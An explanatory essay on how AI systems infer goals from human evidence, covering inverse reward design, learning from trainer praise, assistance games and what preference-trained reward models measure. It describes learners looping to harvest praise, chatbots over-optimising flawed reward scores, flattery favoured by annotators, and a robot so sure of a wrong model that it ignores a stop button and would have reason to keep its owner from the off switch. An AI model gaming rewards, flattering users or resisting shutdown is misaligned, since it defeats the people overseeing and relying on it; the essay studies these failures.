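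The inference depends heavily on Z. Suppose that a shortcut over the grass saves time worth 2 units, and that Alice can write only two functions, one that makes the robot avoid the grass and one that lets it take the shortcut. She writes the first. If crossing the grass does 3 units of harm, the two functions lead to behaviour worth 0 and −1, so with β = 1 she had a 73% chance of writing the one she did. If the grass doesn't matter, they lead to behaviour worth 0 and 2, and she had only a 12% chance. A robot that started with even odds should now be about 86% sure that the grass matters. The exponential for the function she wrote is e⁰ = 1 in both cases, so all the evidence comes from comparing it with the one she didn't write. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to ordinary speech, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are.

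To calculate Z, the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every function a real designer could write, and there are infinitely many. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of functions. In the other, the robot works out how it would have behaved in training under Alice's function, then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

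The training environment contained no lava, so Alice would have seen the same behaviour whatever weight she gave it. Her function is therefore no evidence about lava either way. Suppose the true weight on lava is −10, 0 or +1, with equal chances, and that crossing it saves 2. The literal robot uses the weight of 0 that Alice's function implies, expects +2 and crosses. The evidential robot still gives each weight a probability of one third, so it expects

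(−10 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 + 2 = −1,

and goes round.

This answer depends heavily on what the robot believed beforehand. If the possible weights were −10, 0 and +10, the average would be 0 and the evidential robot would cross too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average ignores the robot's uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with the average weights. Their robot draws a sample of plausible weights and plans for the worst of them at each step. It would value crossing at −10 + 2 = −8 and stay out of the lava under either set of beliefs. But it also avoids unfamiliar things that might be very good. If a strange shiny patch were worth −1, 0 or +10, the robot would leave it alone, even though visiting it is worth +3 on average.

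Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this robot on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could detect lava, but Alice's function gave lava no meaningful weight. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. In both versions, the robot that treated the function as evidence ended up in the lava less often than the literal robot.

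Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a harder test where the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. When Alice's reward function was a formula fitted directly to these numbers, the results were about as good as in the simple versions. Both robots did worse when the function relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could easily label a lava square as the target. The experiment shows that the inference can work when the designer behaves as the model assumes, but the designer was simulated, and the researchers left tests with people for later.

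An obvious improvement is to get more evidence from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the robot asks the designer to choose between reward functions, and picks the questions whose answers should be most informative. The paper reports that this did substantially better than the original method in test environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the robot combines them as separate observations. If Alice wrote one for a volcano, it would be direct evidence about lava, but a person or the robot would first have to think of volcanoes.

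### Praise from a trainer

Many people can't write a reward function but can tell when a robot is doing well. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER, a method for training a program with signals of approval and disapproval. They argue that a trainer who watches closely has already considered the long-term effects of an action. For example, if a robot turns towards the kitchen to fetch a cup, the trainer can praise the turn before it gets the cup.

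On this reading, praise is closer to the mouse's V, an estimate of future reward, than to r. TAMER therefore learns to predict how much praise each action would get and picks the action with the highest prediction, without adding up future praise. It ignores silence because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that feedback does depend on what the learner did before. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. For the first two rounds, the dog either walked straight through those squares, took a slow but acceptable route, or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the slow route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the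 first step of that round +9.8 on average if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been acceptable and −10.8 if it had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH, treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action is better than what the learner usually does. The technical name for this is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a and then carrying on as usual, and V(s) is the expected total from carrying on as usual throughout. Suppose the expected total is 2 for trampling the flowers, 6 for a detour and 8 for the best route. If a dog always tramples the flowers, the trainer should give it 6 − 2 = +4 for trying the detour. Once it always takes the detour, the trainer should give it 8 − 6 = +2 for trying the best route. TAMER would treat these numbers as fixed ratings of the two routes and send the dog back to the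 detour, because 4 is more than 2. COACH would make the best route more likely, because it treats any positive number as a sign of improvement.

The dog experiment supports COACH's general idea better than its formula. A dog that took the slow route in all three rounds was doing as well as usual, so its advantage was 0, yet people gave it −18.3. They seem to have compared the dog with some absolute standard as well as with its own past. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges if the feedback equals the advantage, a condition the feedback in the dog experiment did not meet. But MacGlashan and colleagues taught a physical robot five behaviours with COACH, so real feedback may be close enough to the advantage in practice.

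A trainer's silence can also be evidence of whether an action was right. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) interpret feedback as communication whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy. Suppose one trainer praises 80% of correct actions and scolds 10% of wrong ones, while another praises 10% of correct actions and scolds 80% of wrong ones. If a learner's action was equally likely to be right or wrong, silence from the first trainer lowers the probability that it was right to about 18%, while silence from the second raises it to about 82%.

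### Why a learner might walk in circles

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked whether people use rewards to create an incentive or to send a message. The two usually look the same, but an observer can tell them apart when a learner could earn rewards by going round in a loop.

Suppose a dog's owner gives it +1 for each step towards the house, +1 for going in, which ends the session, and −0.5 for each step away. A dog on the doorstep can go in for +1. Or it can step back and forward again, which earns −0.5 + 1 = +0.5 every time. If it multiplies each later reward by 0.9 per step, stepping back and forth forever is worth

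(−0.5 + 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.1,

so it never goes in. A TAMER learner compares only +1 and −0.5, and goes in. So does a learner that takes the numbers as messages about which steps are right. The owner could fix the incentive by making a step back cost as much as a step forward earns. Potential shaping has the same effect when there is no discounting, because the extra rewards around any loop add up to 0.

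Most people left such loops when Ho and colleagues had them train virtual dogs to follow a path into a house and stay out of the garden. Feedback ranged from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Of 39 people, 36 gave feedback that let the dog gain net reward from at least one loop. One six-step loop earned an average of +1.20 even though it went up the path and back through the garden. The results were similar when the options were all physical rewards and punishments, and when they were all words.

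In a later experiment, 180 people each trained one of six learning programs for ten simulated days. Two of the programs treated feedback as messages about the right behaviour, and people taught them the whole task fairly easily. The other four were designed to maximise their rewards. They learned to stay on the path, but typically walked up and down it collecting praise instead of going into the house. A simulated teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished going backwards succeeded with all six programs, so these four could be taught. But Ho and colleagues found no sign that people cut their praise when a program was exploiting it.

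These experiments are good evidence that people don't naturally design incentives, at least for virtual dogs, but weaker evidence that they all mean the same thing by a reward. In the first experiment, 15 people mostly rewarded correct steps, while 16 seemed to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. People also praise less as a learner improves. After a dog had performed perfectly for seven days, the six-step loop earned about +0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

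Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had already found the same problem in programs that learned from real trainers. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER programs, 45 had given more praise than criticism in total, so most tasks are likely to contain a loop that a program can repeat to accumulate praise. Knox and Stone tested models of 19 trainers' feedback in a task where a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. They had a program maximise the praise each model predicted. With no discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of them did. The trainers had been teaching a program that considered only immediate praise, so they may have adapted their feedback to it.

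A program that looks only at immediate praise avoids the loops, but it learns what to do and not what the trainer wants done. If someone blocks the path, a dog that knows only which steps earned praise is stuck, whereas a dog that knows its owner wants it indoors can look for another way in. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found that programs could successfully look further ahead if the task continued after they reached the goal. Suppose the owner carries the dog back to the start each time it goes in. Walking to the house then earns +1 a step indefinitely, while going back and forth on the doorstep earns an average of +0.25 a step. The problem partly returned when the programs updated their estimates mostly for nearby situations.

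### Choices as evidence

Writing a reward function and praising a dog are both choices. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a single scheme for interpreting these and other choices, such as demonstrating a task, comparing two results, pushing a robot away and switching it off. The robot considers what else the person could have done and what each option would have led to. It then assumes, as in the formula for Alice, that the person was more likely to choose options that lead to higher true reward.

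Suppose a robot is carrying a tray and its owner switches it off. With β = 1, she had an 88% chance of switching it off if letting it continue was worth −2 to her, and a 12% chance if it was worth +2. If the robot initially considered these two values equally likely, it should now be 88% confident that it was doing something wrong. If she could have reached the switch but left the robot on, it should be equally confident that carrying the tray is fine. If she was asleep, leaving it on wasn't a choice and so isn't evidence of what she values.

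The scheme makes it easy to combine different kinds of evidence, but someone has to specify which options a person considered, and what she thought they would lead to, before the formula gives an answer. A dog owner who gives a biscuit for a step forward might be choosing between incentives, between messages, or between praising this dog and watching television. Ho and colleagues' experiments show how much can go wrong if someone specifies the options or their expected results badly.

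### When the person is trying to teach

In the work described so far, the person produces evidence and the machine interprets it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the two as partners in a game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a hidden parameter θ. The person knows θ, but the machine knows only how probable each possible value of θ is. Sharing the reward gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, although neither teaching nor learning is a separate goal.

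The human may even do something she would otherwise consider second best. Suppose a woman loves either apples or pears, and the robot thinks both are equally likely. She can buy a mixed basket, which is worth 6 to her either way, or a basket of her favourite fruit, which is worth 5. The robot then plants a tree, which is worth 20 if it bears her favourite fruit and 0 otherwise. If she buys the mixed basket, the robot has to guess, and the total is 6 + 10 = 16 on average. If she buys only apples, the robot plants an apple tree and the total is 5 + 20 = 25. Her choice would puzzle an observer who assumed she was just shopping, because the mixed basket is worth more to her.

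The dog trainers suggest that people do send messages like this. But *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) raises the concern that teaching optimally is hard, because a person has to think about how the robot learns as well as the task. With complicated robots, it could be easier just to do the task well. A robot that always assumes it is being taught could also be misled. For example, if the shop had run out of mixed baskets, buying apples would show much less.

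These games are also hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains how to turn such a game into a planning problem for a single agent. Each step of the plan includes a rule that gives the human's action for each possible goal. With five actions and ten goals, there are 5¹⁰ possible rules, or nearly ten million, at every step.

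According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments on these games, now often called assistance games, had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters. They took place in small grid worlds, with goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* works on a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, using techniques from game-playing programs and models of human behaviour. If all of those goals were equally likely, identifying one would take at least 1,329 yes-or-no answers. No user would answer that many questions, so a practical assistant has to start with good expectations about what people want, or start helping before it knows the exact goal.

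### The wrong model of a person

All of these methods rely on a model of how people choose, and an incorrect model can be worse than none. Suppose Alice's robot wrongly believes that she tested it on a map with lava, and that she could have written a function that made it go around. If lava's true weight were −10, crossing would have been worth −8 in that test, and she would almost certainly have added a penalty. So although the function is the same as before, the robot's probability for −10 drops from one third to about 0.02% with β = 1. The robot is now confident that the lava is safe, and estimates that crossing is worth about +2.5.

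One reply is to let the robot be uncertain about the person as well as her goal, so that it considers several values of β, teaching strategies and environments that Alice might have had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their model of designers' errors is too simple and should allow for systematic mistakes. But the more kinds of mistake the robot considers, the less it learns from each choice, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's mistakes can't be worked out from her behaviour alone.

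Another objection is that a robot that defers to people because it is unsure what they want will stop deferring once it becomes sure enough. Suppose a robot can take an action worth either +2 or −2 to its owner, who makes the right decision about whether to stop it 90% of the time. If the robot is 80% sure that the action is good, going ahead is worth 1.2 on average and letting her decide is worth 1.4, so it lets her decide. If it is 95% sure, going ahead is worth 1.8 and letting her decide is worth 1.7, so it goes ahead.

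If the robot is right to be 95% sure, this is arguably what a good assistant should do, since its owner does better on average by her own standards. But a robot with the wrong model can be just as sure. Suppose Alice presses a button asking the robot to stop as it heads for the lava. Its model gives a 90% chance that she would press the button if the lava were harmful and a 10% chance if it weren't. The probability it assigns to the lava being harmful rises only from 0.02% to about 0.16%, and it carries on.

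A robot that was less certain of its model would respond better. If it had assigned a 20% probability to Alice never having considered lava, her button press would raise its estimate of the probability of harm from about 7% to about 39%, and it would go round. With a 5% probability, it would still cross. Alice could avoid relying on these probabilities by fitting a button that cuts the power, but a robot that is sure it knows what she wants would then have a reason to keep her away from the button.

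## What does the score of a reward model trained on human preferences measure?

Alice could write a reward function for reaching a pot of gold, but nobody knows how to write one for a good letter of condolence. Chatbot developers therefore train reward models on choices that people, or other AI systems, make between pairs of replies. Like Alice's function, the model's score is only evidence of what anyone wants, and how good that evidence is depends on what influenced the choices.

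### From choices to scores

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard method. Each training example consists of a request, the reply that an annotator chose and the reply she rejected. The network gives each reply a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into the probability that people will choose reply a over reply b:

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

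Training makes the actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))).

Suppose the network scores two letters of condolence at 1.2 and 0.2, and the annotator chooses the second. The network gave that choice a 27% probability, so the loss is 1.31. Training then raises the chosen letter's score and lowers the other's, with a push proportional to the 73% probability the network gave the rejected letter. If the annotator had chosen the first letter, the loss would have been 0.31 and the push a little over a third as strong.

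Statisticians use the same formula to rank sports teams, which play each other many times. Reward models have far fewer comparisons for each reply, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. In one public ranking of 130 chatbots, each chatbot took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, but a reply in a reward model's training data usually appears in only one. The model's score for a reply is therefore mostly a guess based on similar replies.

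### What a difference of one point means

The formula contains only the difference between two scores. If annotators always compare replies to the same request, you can add 100 to the score of every reply to that request without changing any predicted choice. So a recipe that scores 3 needn't be better than a letter of condolence that scores 1. A developer who kept only replies scoring above 2 might keep bad recipes and discard good letters.

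Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, dealt with this by shifting each reward model's scores so that replies from the chatbot before training averaged 0. This makes different reward models easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether the recipe is better than the letter. Annotators could compare replies to different requests, which would put the scores on a common scale. Sun and colleagues favour such comparisons because the replies tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. But it isn't clear what someone would mean by calling a recipe better than a letter of condolence.

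If two replies to the same request differ in score by 1, people should choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. The figure rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 99% for a gap of 4.6. Sun and colleagues derive the formula from one of several processes that could produce these percentages. They assume that every reply has a fixed true utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the differences between these biases follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution. If the differences followed a standard normal distribution instead, 73% would correspond to a gap of about 0.6.

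The spread of the annotators' biases matters more. Careful annotators prefer a reply that is truly better by 1 about 73% of the time, and annotators who are twice as erratic prefer a reply that is truly better by 2 just as often. So you can't tell from the score how much better a reply is without knowing how reliably annotators notice the difference.

The gap between two replies' scores also doesn't measure how much the difference between them matters. Suppose 99% of people prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, while 73% prefer a reply that tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance to one that tells him to rest. The gap is 4.6 for the spelling mistake and 1 for the medical advice, even though the advice matters more.

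### Is the order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that if the aim is to find the best reply, the reward model only has to put the replies in the right order, so developers don't need the size of the gap between them. Any increasing function of the true utility gives that order, and an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a reply will win its comparison can supply one.

This is right for best-of-n sampling, in which a chatbot writes n replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores are all positive, squaring them wouldn't change which reply is kept. Sun and colleagues limit the claim to settings like this.

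Rescaling scores can change which option has the highest average, even if the outcomes stay in the same order. Suppose a travel assistant that maximises the average score can book a dependable hotel, which scores 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be wonderful, scoring 3, or terrible, scoring 0. The risky hotel averages 1.5, so the assistant books it. Taking the square root of every score keeps the three outcomes in the same order but lowers the risky hotel's average to about 0.87. The assistant then books the dependable hotel, which still scores 1.

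Reinforcement learning for chatbots also uses the size of the gaps. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, and the best policy under the usual penalty is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(r ÷ β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, two replies that were equally likely and whose scores differ by 1 end up with probabilities of 73% and 27%. Doubling every score changes these to 88% and 12%.

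Even if people would usually choose one reply over another, it doesn't follow that the first is twice as good, or worth taking a risk to get. A developer can ignore this problem when using the scores only to pick the top reply, but not when reading them as utilities.

### When annotators disagree

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. The reward model has to give each reply a single score, even if different people want different things.

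Given unlimited data and comparison pairs chosen uniformly at random, a reward model trained on human preferences provably ranks replies by their average chance of winning a comparison, as in a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B gets the highest score because it wins 70% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 60%, even though most annotators prefer A to B.

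| Reply | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 above A, which wrongly implies that 58% of people would choose B over A. If the annotators had never seen C, A would have scored about 0.4 above B. A reply's score therefore depends partly on which other replies the developer showed the annotators.

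B may still be the better choice, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% of people rank A last. That depends on how strongly people prefer one reply to another, which the comparisons don't show. Suppose the majority value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the minority value A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.5. Then A is worth 6 on average and B is worth 1. If the majority instead value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, A is worth 0.6 on average and B is worth 0.94. People would make the same choices in every comparison in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

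Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth −0.5 to 80% of users and 10 to the other 20%. Including it is worth 1.6 on average, but a reply that includes it loses four out of five comparisons with a reply that omits it, so it scores about 1.4 lower.

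The Borda count also rewards lying. In the example with three replies, the majority could make their favorite, A, win by claiming to rank B last. B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A highest at 60%.

### Error, ignorance and flattery

Siththaranjan and colleagues also treat people's mistakes as hidden context. If the errors have the same distribution for every reply and average out to zero, they are mostly harmless, because the scores still rank the replies by average utility.

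Annotators' shared liking for flattery doesn't average out. Suppose a man asks for comments on his poem. Judging only by usefulness, annotators would choose an honest reply over a flattering one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If flattery adds 1.5 to the flattering reply's score, the gap becomes −0.5 and they choose the honest reply only 38% of the time. Hiring more annotators would give a more precise estimate of −0.5, and the reward model has no way to detect the bias from their choices.

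Annotators can also miss things. Someone who compares two computer programs without running them may choose the one with tidier comments, and a reward model that predicts her choice perfectly will have learned to favor tidy comments. Conversely, an annotator may use information that the reward model lacks, such as the date, to choose the reply that was correct that week.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how much of people's choices the text of the replies leaves unexplained. It tested 20 language models as judges on several sets of comparisons. On one set of ordinary people's preferences, the best judge agreed with the people 69.8% of the time. On comparisons adapted from RewardBench 2, where most of the replies are right or wrong in some checkable way, half of the judges scored over 90%. None of the judges reached 70% on the first set probably in part because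 people disagree with each other or choose inconsistently, though the judges may also understand facts better than tastes.

### Judging the outcome or the decision

Researchers also train reward models on choices between short clips of behaviour, such as a car driving through a town. The usual model adds up the rewards in each clip and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) proposes instead that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much worse the driver did than the best possible driver would have.

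Suppose a car starts five steps from home and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip the car takes two steps towards home, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each of them half the time. But after the first clip the car can still get home in a total of five steps, the minimum, while after the second it needs seven more, for a total of nine. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first. Most people surely would, and Knox and colleagues found that the regret model fitted real people's choices better.

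If people judge by regret but researchers assume they are adding up rewards, the network learns something close to the advantage of each action, as in the dog-training method COACH, and the researchers mistake it for reward, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). In the example, a step towards home gets 0 and a step away gets −2. These numbers are a good guide to driving in that town. But if a bridge closes and the only way home starts with a step in the other direction, that step still gets −2, as if it were a mistake. A reward of −1 per step would send the car along the new route.

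This problem mostly doesn't arise with chatbots. When two complete replies answer the same request and nothing happens afterwards, the best possible total is the same for both. If that total is 4 and the replies are worth 3 and 1, their regrets are 1 and 3, so they differ by 2 in both worth and regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) accordingly reports that the main method of training chatbots on human feedback can be derived from either model. The two models could differ again when people judge part of a long conversation or a few steps of an agent's work, because what happens next then matters.

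### Pushing the score too far

A score that predicts people's choices well on ordinary replies may still fail on the replies that a chatbot learns to write. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example. A chatbot writes one of three replies, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because it overrates some superficial feature of the rare reply.

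If the chatbot writes one reply, the average quality is 0.74. If the developer takes the best-scoring of four, the average rises to 0.84, since the good reply usually scores highest. If the developer takes the best-scoring of 100 using the same reward model, the average drops to 0.47, because the rare bad reply, which the model mistakenly scores highest, turns up 87% of the time.

Gao and colleagues measured this effect, which they call over-optimisation, in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. They then optimised a chatbot against a smaller model's score and tracked its gold score.

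The gold score rose and then fell. They measured how far the chatbot's replies had moved from their starting point by d, the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, and found that these curves fitted well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives a gold score that peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to taking the best of about 148 replies. At d = 3, or the best of about 22,000, the score falls to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

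Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with a variance of 1, a reply that scores 4 above average has an expected quality only 2 above average, as when the teacher halved her first reward. But expected quality would still always rise with the score. The gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, so the errors must have been larger or more systematic in the kinds of replies that optimisation produced.

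Larger reward models and more data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues didn't find an explicit law for the effect of more data. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, when GPT-4 judges quality, the second formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on the comparisons.

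The main weakness of the 2022 experiment is that the preference labels came from a network standing in for people. This network was from the same family as the reward model being tested, and it labelled every pair without noise. The experiment therefore shows how the tested model departs from the labelling network under optimization, but not how far that network would have departed from real people.

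### Do better scores make better chatbots?

The usual test of a reward model is accuracy, the proportion of comparisons in which it gives the better reply a higher score. RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 requests in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. In five of them, the reward model has to pick the one good reply out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The sixth has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The best model in the 2025 paper scored 84.1% overall.

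A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is a good guide to how well it works in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies on tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the test performance of the replies it picked was 0.87.

Benchmark scores are a much worse guide to how well a reward model will work in reinforcement learning. The same researchers trained a chatbot with 17 of the reward models, using PPO. The chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and a comparable chatbot trained directly on the preferences averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models did badly, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced chatbots that averaged about 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because the researchers had built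 them from a different line of language models than the chatbot.

Other groups report similar problems. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher score on that benchmark didn't necessarily produce a better chatbot. In that study, a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to make the chatbot's replies longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable.

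Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They used another reward model to supply the "true" scores, as in Gao's experiment. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement in "true" score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Part of their explanation is that some errors do no harm and others help.

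For example, suppose a chatbot gives an excellent reply 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and a bad one otherwise, and that these are worth 1, 0.8 and −1. The average is −0.62. In a simple version of the training, each reply gains ground at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average:

excellent: 0.01 × (1 + 0.62) ≈ 0.016,

mediocre: 0.20 × (0.8 + 0.62) ≈ 0.284.

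The mediocre reply gains about 18 times as fast as the excellent one, and the chatbot can get stuck on it for a very long time. A less accurate reward model would train the chatbot better in this case. If it wrongly scored the mediocre reply at −1, the average would fall to −0.98, the mediocre reply would start to decline, and the excellent one would gain at about 0.020.

So good results after training don't show that a score measures what people prefer. When Shang and colleagues ignored errors that were probably harmless according to their theory, the correlation usually improved but still didn't exceed 0.4.

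Lai and colleagues looked at the reasons behind the scores, using judges that write an explanation before choosing a reply. In one example, a person says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly chooses the kinder reply, but gives its bullet points as the reason. The accuracy of two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed by no more than 0.6 points on any of three benchmarks. On one of them, 40% of Qwen's correct choices came with a bad explanation, compared with 59% of RRM's. When the researchers used each judge to train a chatbot, the one trained with Qwen kept improving, while the one trained with RRM got much worse even as its reward rose.

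Across the judges the researchers used to train chatbots, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated at only 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 with the chatbots' average performance on separate tests in areas such as maths, coding and conversation. When a choice counted as correct only if the explanation was also sound, the correlations rose to 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96. These high figures need to be replicated elsewhere, because they come from a handful of judges, two of which the researchers had trained to give sound explanations. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and marked the judges against them, so "sound" partly means "agrees with Gemini's explanation". Still, the comparison between Qwen and RRM clearly shows that two sets of nearly equal scores measured different things.

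### Are preferences the right target?

Even a reward model that predicted every choice perfectly might measure the wrong thing. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which treats human preferences as basic. On this approach, an AI system serves one person well if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible, and serves many people well if it satisfies some combination of theirs. Familiar difficulties include preferences that change, preferences for harming others and how to combine different people's preferences.

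*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up the criticism and adds that current training methods treat preferences, and the unexamined values behind them, as if they were the same for everyone and never changed. The Pell Grant example illustrates how preferences differ between people. They can also change over time. In October, a student may prefer a chatbot that writes her essays, but by June she may wish it had made her write them herself. A reward model trained on her October choice has no record of that change.

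I think the best defence of current methods is that developers can treat preferences as evidence about values, as de Font-Reaulx treats reward. But this requires more than current methods provide, because developers would have to consider what else could have caused a preference, just as a doctor who treats a high thermometer reading as evidence of fever has to consider whether a hot-water bottle caused it. In the Bradley–Terry formula, every choice depends only on the difference in scores plus random noise. The formula doesn't separately account for flattery, what the annotator couldn't see or what she will think later. So a developer who uses it without further corrections is in practice treating the preferences as the target, even if she calls them evidence.

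One improvement is to stop forcing the disagreement into a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a range of possible scores for each reply, described for instance by a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The probability of choosing a over b is then

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) ÷ √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A reply that half of people love and half hate can then have the same mean as one that everyone finds acceptable, but a larger s.

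They tested this on a set of comparisons in which some annotators had been instructed to choose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model isn't given the instruction each annotator was following. When trained on all the data, it scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of tests with "jailbreaks", which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model trained only on the helpfulness choices did so in 52.4% of these tests. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices did so in 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful replies to ordinary requests.

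The new models detected the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data without being given information about it. In one version, the text could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two together. Judging each reply by the bottom 1% of its range of scores, instead of its average, cut the rate of harmful choices to 13.4% in the best version. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

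These figures describe which replies the reward models favoured, not how a chatbot trained on them would behave. The new models also learn only from comparisons, so the proof that comparisons can't always reveal average utility applies to them. They can flag the Pell Grant as something people disagree about, but they may not detect that one side has much more at stake.

Another option is to make the hidden context visible. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow particular people's preferences, and reports that its scores predict performance after training much better than other benchmarks do. Following individual preferences helps when someone asks for advice about her own life, but it would also give a poet who likes flattery more of it.

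Developers who know which instruction each annotator followed can also train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but they then have to combine the scores. A reply that scores 2 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness totals −1 with equal weights and +3 if helpfulness counts three times as much. The annotators' choices used to train the two models don't determine the weights. Each model's zero point is also arbitrary, so the sign of a total means nothing until someone decides what to compare the reply with.

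## Do the features inside a reward model match human values?

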